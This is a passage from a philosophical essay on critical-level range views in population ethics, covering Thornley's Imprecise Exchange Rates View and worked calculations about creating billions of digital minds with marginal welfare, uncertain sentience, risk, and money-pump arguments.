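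In a later paper, *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley raises a related problem about where one life stops and another begins. Emile has a stretch of life worth 5, then enters a machine that replaces some of his cells and psychological features, and whoever walks out has a stretch worth 4. If this is all one life and welfare adds up, its value is 9 − c, which is better than an undivided life at 8. If the machine replaces slightly more of Emile, so that a new person walks out, the value is 9 − 2c, which is incomparable even with a life at 6.

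Thornley finds it hard to believe that a few cells and memories could matter this much. A defender could phase in the second subtraction as the machine replaces more of Emile, which would remove the jump. Thornley sets undistinguished lives aside in that paper, but the objection applies to Gustafsson's theory, which also subtracts a critical level once per life.

His complaint about lives of equal length starts by comparing a turbulent life, with great highs and terrible lows, to a drab life with only Muzak and potatoes. With the right mix of highs and lows, neither life seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because adding ketchup to the drab life improves it without making it better than the turbulent one, so the two lives are incomparable.

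The ordinary range view can't allow this, because it assigns each life a single number and any two numbers are comparable. Gustafsson's range for moments helps only when the lives differ in length. If both last 10,000 hours, we subtract both 10,000 × w_T and w_L from each, so the subtractions cancel and the life with more total welfare is better. But the case of the turbulent and drab lives is just as convincing when they are equally long.

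### Imprecise exchange rates

In Thornley's own theory, the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, the incomparability arises in trade-offs between goods and bads. In one of his examples, a child can have dessert only after eating a hundred peas. The trade may be neither worth making nor worth refusing, and this may still be true with one pea fewer.

In the simplest version, happiness and suffering are the only things that matter. A life with happiness h and suffering s has the value

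r × h − (1 − r) × s,

where r is the weight on happiness. Several weights are admissible, say all those from 0.4 to 0.6. One population is at least as good as another if its total value is at least as great at every admissible weight. The theory subtracts no critical level, so adding a life makes the world better exactly when the life is good for the one who lives it, and the Weak Sadistic Conclusion doesn't arise.

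A life with 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering has a value of 1 at r = 0.4 and 2 at r = 0.6. A life with 10 units of happiness and 6 of suffering has a value of 0.4 at r = 0.4 and 3.6 at r = 0.6. The first life is better at r = 0.4 and the second is better at r = 0.6, so the two are incomparable, whatever their lengths. This incomparability comes from a conflict between two kinds of value, which Nebel found missing from the ordinary range view. Thornley credits Rabinowicz with the underlying idea of weighting the dimensions of welfare in different ways.

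The theory also avoids the problem about seconds of happiness. A life with some happiness and no suffering has positive value at every weight, so three lives with one second of happiness each are better than one life with two seconds of it. For the same reason, purely happy lives can't stop a wonderful population from being better than a terrible one.

Adding mixed lives, which contain both happiness and suffering, can still stop a happy population from being better than a miserable one. A life with 8 units of happiness and 7 of suffering has a value of −1 at r = 0.4 and 2 at r = 0.6, so it is undistinguished in Gustafsson's sense. Suppose one population has a thousand people with 100 units of happiness each and no suffering, and another has a thousand people with 100 units of suffering each and no happiness. Adding slightly more than 100,000 of the mixed lives to the happy population stops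 it from being better than the miserable one. Thornley accepts this kind of greediness because the added lives contain something bad.

Small differences also still matter somewhat when lives contain both happiness and suffering. At r = 0.5, a life with 9 units of happiness and 9 of suffering has a value of 0, and the pain of an extra hangnail makes it negative. One life without the hangnail is therefore not worse than any number of otherwise identical lives with it. Thornley welcomes this result, on the grounds that choosing the population with the better lives is not worse when the lives in at least one of the populations are neither good nor bad.

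The theory's biggest drawback concerns lives that contain almost nothing. On Thornley's view, a life with no happiness and no suffering is exactly neutral, so adding even a gumdrop's worth of pleasure makes it good. Enough of these slightly good lives are then better than any population of wonderful lives, just as on the total view. Gustafsson, Broome and Rabinowicz all treat results like this as a reason to reject theories that allow exactly neutral lives.

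Thornley replies that we misjudge these lives because we imagine ourselves living them. A human who had only Muzak and potatoes would be bored, and boredom is bad, so that life isn't free of suffering. He thinks we should instead picture dreamless sleep plus a gumdrop's worth of pleasure, and he doesn't find the conclusion so repugnant about such lives. In lives with substantial suffering, a gumdrop matters much less. With 6 units of suffering, a life is bad if it has 4 units of happiness or fewer and good only if it has at least 9.

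## Creating vast numbers of digital minds with marginal welfare

A range of critical levels matters most when many lives fall inside it, and creating digital minds could add billions of such lives. If the range is (0, 4), creating one mind at welfare level 2 makes the world neither better nor worse. If a project that would otherwise be clearly good or clearly bad also creates billions of these minds, the project as a whole can make the world neither better nor worse.

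The formula behind this claim, the theorem that extends it to risk, and the arguments about incomplete preferences have all been published. The calculations about digital populations only apply the formula to invented numbers. Thornley discusses related cases in which people are duplicated or gradually replaced, but those people are human.

### How many minds, and how good their lives might be

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. One adds up digital minds across possible uses, such as virtual friends, and the other starts from the growth of computing power. The use-based estimate has a median of about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 874 million in 2045. The uncertainty is very large, and the top of the 95% interval for 2050 is about 91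 billion.

Shiller's summary says there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but the abstract Shiller submitted in December 2025 gives hundreds of millions by 2050. The medians fall between the two. These figures count systems with observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, so they may include systems with no welfare.

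For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, or computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 50% chance that one will exist by 2050. If the first one arrives by 2040, the median forecast was that digital minds would have the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years.

Capacity is how good or bad a life could be, and the experts disagreed about how good these lives would actually be. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer for the minds' collective welfare was 5 and the mean was 4.4, but 20% of those who answered expected it to be negative. A mildly positive total could come from many mildly good lives or from very good and very bad lives that nearly cancel out. On the range view, this difference doesn't affect the value of creating the whole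 population, which depends only on the number of lives and their average welfare.

Cheap copying is one reason to expect digital minds to have marginal lives. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that producers could keep adding minds until each one earns only what it costs to run. Owners would also have a reason to delete a mind as soon as a newer edition could earn more on the same hardware, which could result in extremely large numbers of short lives. A life of a few hours can be pleasant throughout and still have low total welfare.

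But subsistence wages don't determine how a mind feels. Hunger, boredom and tolerance limit human pleasure, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could build digital minds without these limits. A mind that earns just enough to pay for its electricity might then enjoy every moment. If it ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, it could also fit decades of experience into a few weeks. These are two of the nine ways they list that digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. Lives this good could lie well above the neutral range, in which case creating them would be an improvement at every critical level in the range.

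If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, a budget produces the most welfare when spent on vast numbers of tiny minds. Suppose it could pay for either 100 minds at level 1 or 10 minds at level 8. On the total view, the 100 minds are better, by 100 to 80. On the range view, the 10 minds contribute between 40 and 80, so creating them improves the world. The 100 minds contribute between −300 and 100, so creating them is incomparable with creating nobody.

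### Losses, gains and bad lives

Suppose a project would create N digital minds at welfare level 2. They would add N(2 − c) to total value, where c is the critical level. This is close to 2N when c is near 0 and close to −2N when c is near 4.

If the project reduces each person's welfare by 1 unit, the total change is N(2 − c) − 8 billion. This is negative near c = 4 however large N is, so the project can never make the world better. Near c = 0, the change is positive if N is more than 4 billion. The project therefore makes the world worse if it creates up to 4 billion minds. If it creates more, it is incomparable with doing nothing. The total view has the same threshold, but on that view the project makes the world better if it creates more than 4 billion minds.

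If the project instead gives each person 5 units, the change is 40 billion + N(2 − c). This is positive throughout the range if N is at most 20 billion. With more minds than that, the change is negative near c = 4, so the project is incomparable with doing nothing. An economy that made everyone alive much better off would therefore not count as an improvement if it also created 21 billion marginal minds. On the total view, the extra minds would add to the gain.

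Some of the minds may have bad lives. Suppose that the project doesn't affect existing people but creates M minds at −10 along with the N minds at 2. The change is 2N − 10M − (N + M)c, which is negative at every c in the range unless N is more than 5M. With a billion minds at −10, the project makes the world worse on the range view if it creates up to 5 billion minds at 2. If it creates more, it is an improvement on the total view but incomparable with doing nothing on the range view, however many it creates.

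The thresholds also depend on the minds' welfare level within the range. Minds at level w can cancel a loss of L units if there are more than L/w of them, and a gain of G units if there are more than G/(4 − w). At level 0.1, it takes more than 80 billion minds to cancel the loss of 8 billion units but only about 10.3 billion to cancel the gain of 40 billion. At level 3.9, it takes about 2.1 billion to cancel the loss and 400 billion to cancel the gain. So each mind whose life is barely good can cancel a much larger benefit to people than harm.

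For minds at level 2, the thresholds of 4 billion and 20 billion are well above Shiller's medians but within the 95% interval for 2050. The thresholds would be lower for projects that affect fewer people. If a project lowers the welfare of a million people by 1 unit each, the threshold is half a million minds at level 2.

### Counting copies and brief instances

The range view subtracts a critical level c once for each life, so the number of lives matters. A digital mind that runs for 1,000 hours and gains 1 unit of welfare per hour contributes 1,000 − c, which is at least 996, so creating it makes the world better.

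Suppose a company instead runs the software as 500 separate instances, each lasting two hours. If each instance is a separate life, their total welfare is still 1,000, but they contribute 1,000 − 500c. This is less than the single life contributes at every c in the range, so splitting the life makes the outcome worse. Gustafsson's second range, for moments, doesn't affect this comparison because both options contain 1,000 hours. The 500 instances could contribute anything from −1,000 to 1,000, so creating them is incomparable with creating nobody.

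On the total view, the split makes no difference. Many people would agree with the range view that one long life is better than 500 that end after two hours. One possible reason, suggested by Shulman and Bostrom, is that death may be bad in itself, beyond the loss of further life. But the range formula doesn't include the badness of death, so it would rank the lives the same way even if the short ones were complete when they ended.

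It is often unclear how many digital lives there are. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or another instance of the same person. In Shiller's example, one model on one cluster of processors provides conversation for a hundred virtual friends. If the friends are a hundred minds at welfare level 2, they contribute between −200 and 200. If they are one mind with a total welfare of 200, that mind contributes at least 196. A forecast that counts minds by the number of interfaces users encounter, as Shiller does, therefore can't simply supply the N in the formula.

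One of Thornley's cases raises the same problem. A scientist can create either a duplicate of Tutankhamun or an entirely new person whose life would be slightly better. On the range view, creating the new person is better if the duplicate is also a new person. If the duplicate continues Tutankhamun's life, the two outcomes are incomparable. Similarly, restarting a saved digital mind for a period worth 2 units is an improvement if this continues its old life, because the critical level has already been subtracted from that life's value. If the restart begins a new life, it is incomparable with leaving the mind switched off.

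There may be no fact about whether the old life resumes. Thornley has some sympathy for the argument that, in that case, the outcome's value can't depend on how we answer, since nobody can make an outcome better by stipulation. The argument matters especially for digital minds, because people could routinely pause, copy and restart them.

### Uncertain sentience

Suppose a system has a life at welfare level w with probability p, and otherwise has no welfare and contributes nothing. Its expected contribution at critical level c is p(w − c). A lower p brings the contribution closer to zero but doesn't change its sign. If w is 2, the contribution is positive when c is below 2 and negative when c is above 2, whether p is 90% or 1%, so creating the system is still incomparable with not creating it.

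Lederman and colleagues proved a theorem that supports this way of handling risk. They assume a set of value functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as great on every function in the set. They also assume a few basic axioms and that outcomes with the same people are always comparable.

Their other main assumption, Personal Good, underlies the earlier example of Ann, Bea and Cal. It compares two lotteries by people's prospects when each person has the same chance of existing in both.

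Together, these assumptions imply that lotteries must be compared by the expected value of Σ(f(w) − c) at every c in some set of critical levels, where f is a continuous, increasing function. The expression p(w − c) is the simplest case, with f(w) = w. If the set is a bounded interval, the result is expected critical-band utilitarianism.

On this theory, a 10% chance that 10 billion systems all have welfare counts the same as the certainty that 1 billion do. According to *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2023 that there might be a 5–10% chance that the language models of the time were conscious, and at least a 25% chance of digital minds within a decade. If each system has a 10% chance of being a mind at level 2, it takes more than 40 billion systems to cancel a guaranteed loss of 1 unit for each of 8 billion people, and more than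 200 billion to cancel a gain of 5 units each. At 25%, the thresholds are 16 billion and 80 billion.

Uncertainty about how good the lives would be can change the verdict on creating them. If a mind has an 80% chance of a life at welfare level 2 and a 20% chance of a life at 20, its expected welfare is 5.6, so creating it is an improvement. If it has a 70% chance of a life at 2 and a 30% chance of a life at −10, its expected welfare is −1.6, so creating it makes the prospect worse. The experts' disagreement about net welfare therefore matters more to the verdict than their uncertainty about whether the mind would be sentient.

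The objection that Lederman and colleagues base on Negative Dominance also applies to digital minds. Suppose the plan is to create 10 billion minds at level 2. The alternative is a coin toss that creates either 20 billion such minds or none, and gives each of the 8 billion people an extra 0.1 units either way. The coin toss has an expected value 0.8 billion units higher than the plan at every critical level. Yet neither outcome is better than the plan, because creating 20 billion minds has less value than the plan at high critical levels, and creating none has less value at low ones.

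In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) combine a similar principle with a weak version of Personal Good to argue against many kinds of incomparability, including in questions about one person's good. A defender of the range can reject the principle outright or reply, as Lederman and colleagues mention, that the ranking of outcomes is more fundamental than the ranking of lotteries. On this view, if we have good reason to think that some outcomes are incomparable, one of the principles about lotteries must be false.

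### Choosing in stages

The critical level affects the value of creating minds, but not the value of changing the welfare of minds that will exist either way. Suppose that 10 billion minds at welfare level 2 already exist, and that taking 1 unit of welfare from each of the 8 billion people would raise each mind's welfare by 1. The transfer would make the world better, with a net gain of 2 billion units. Creating the minds didn't make the world worse, but after the transfer every human is worse off than before the minds existed. The final outcome is incomparable with the original world.

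Shulman and Bostrom discuss the worry that minds with strong claims to resources would oblige humans to give up their own resources. They cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who used a similar argument to oppose the creation of "posthumans". On the range view, the prospect of these transfers doesn't show that creating such minds would make the world worse.

A different sequence does end in a worse world. Suppose 8 billion people each give up 1 unit to fund 10 billion minds at level 2. Completing the project would change the sum by 12 billion − 10 billion × c, so it is incomparable with doing nothing. The people then cancel the run before any mind exists, and they can't recover what they gave up. Cancelling removes a contribution of 10 billion × (2 − c), so it is also incomparable with going ahead. But the outcome is worse than the starting point, because the people have lost 8 billion units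 and created no minds.

This is the familiar trap for people who choose in stages. A single critical level would again prevent it, because funding the project is an improvement only if the level is below 1.2, and cancelling it is an improvement only if the level is above 2.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson uses a sequence of trades to argue that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose that a planner has A, a world without digital minds, and could switch to B, a world with them. The planner has no preference between the two, and a small fee attached to either doesn't create one. The planner receives four offers in turn, and accepting any of the first three ends the sequence:

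1. Keep A for a small fee.
2. Keep A for a larger fee.
3. Switch to B for free.
4. Either keep A for free or switch to B for a fee.

The planner could keep A for free by declining the first three offers. But Gustafsson reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where either choice is permissible. Declining the third offer could therefore lead to B with a fee, which is worse than B for free, and it couldn't lead to anything the planner prefers to B. Gustafsson concludes that the planner must accept the third offer.

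So the second offer is effectively a choice between A with the larger fee and B, and again either is permissible. If the planner declines the first offer, they could end up paying the larger fee, and neither possible outcome is one they prefer to A with the small fee. The planner must therefore pay the small fee, even though there was a way to keep A for free.

One reply is that the planner can decline the first three offers and then keep A. A planner who is sure not to make a bad choice later doesn't need to guard against it. Gustafsson acknowledges that the precautionary reasoning seems less plausible in that case, but thinks the worry can be answered.

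*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about whether advanced artificial agents will satisfy axioms such as completeness, objects that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions and that a crucial one is probably false. Gustafsson assumes that the rational choice now depends only on what can still happen, not on options already passed up. A defender of the range could reject this assumption and make it a policy never to choose anything worse than an option they turned down earlier.

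The policy would prevent the loss in the funding case, because people who had given up 1 unit each would remember that they could have kept it and would refuse to cancel the minds. But this makes a sunk cost decisive. A new government that had no part in the earlier decision could cancel the project without breaking the policy, and the world would still end up worse than it began.

Gustafsson's argument is also about preferences, not value itself, which may be why he can defend both complete preferences and a range of critical levels. A planner could accept that two worlds are incomparable in value but still use one critical level from the range for every decision. This would prevent the loss, but the choice of level would determine whether to create billions of minds, and the range gives no reason to choose one level over another.
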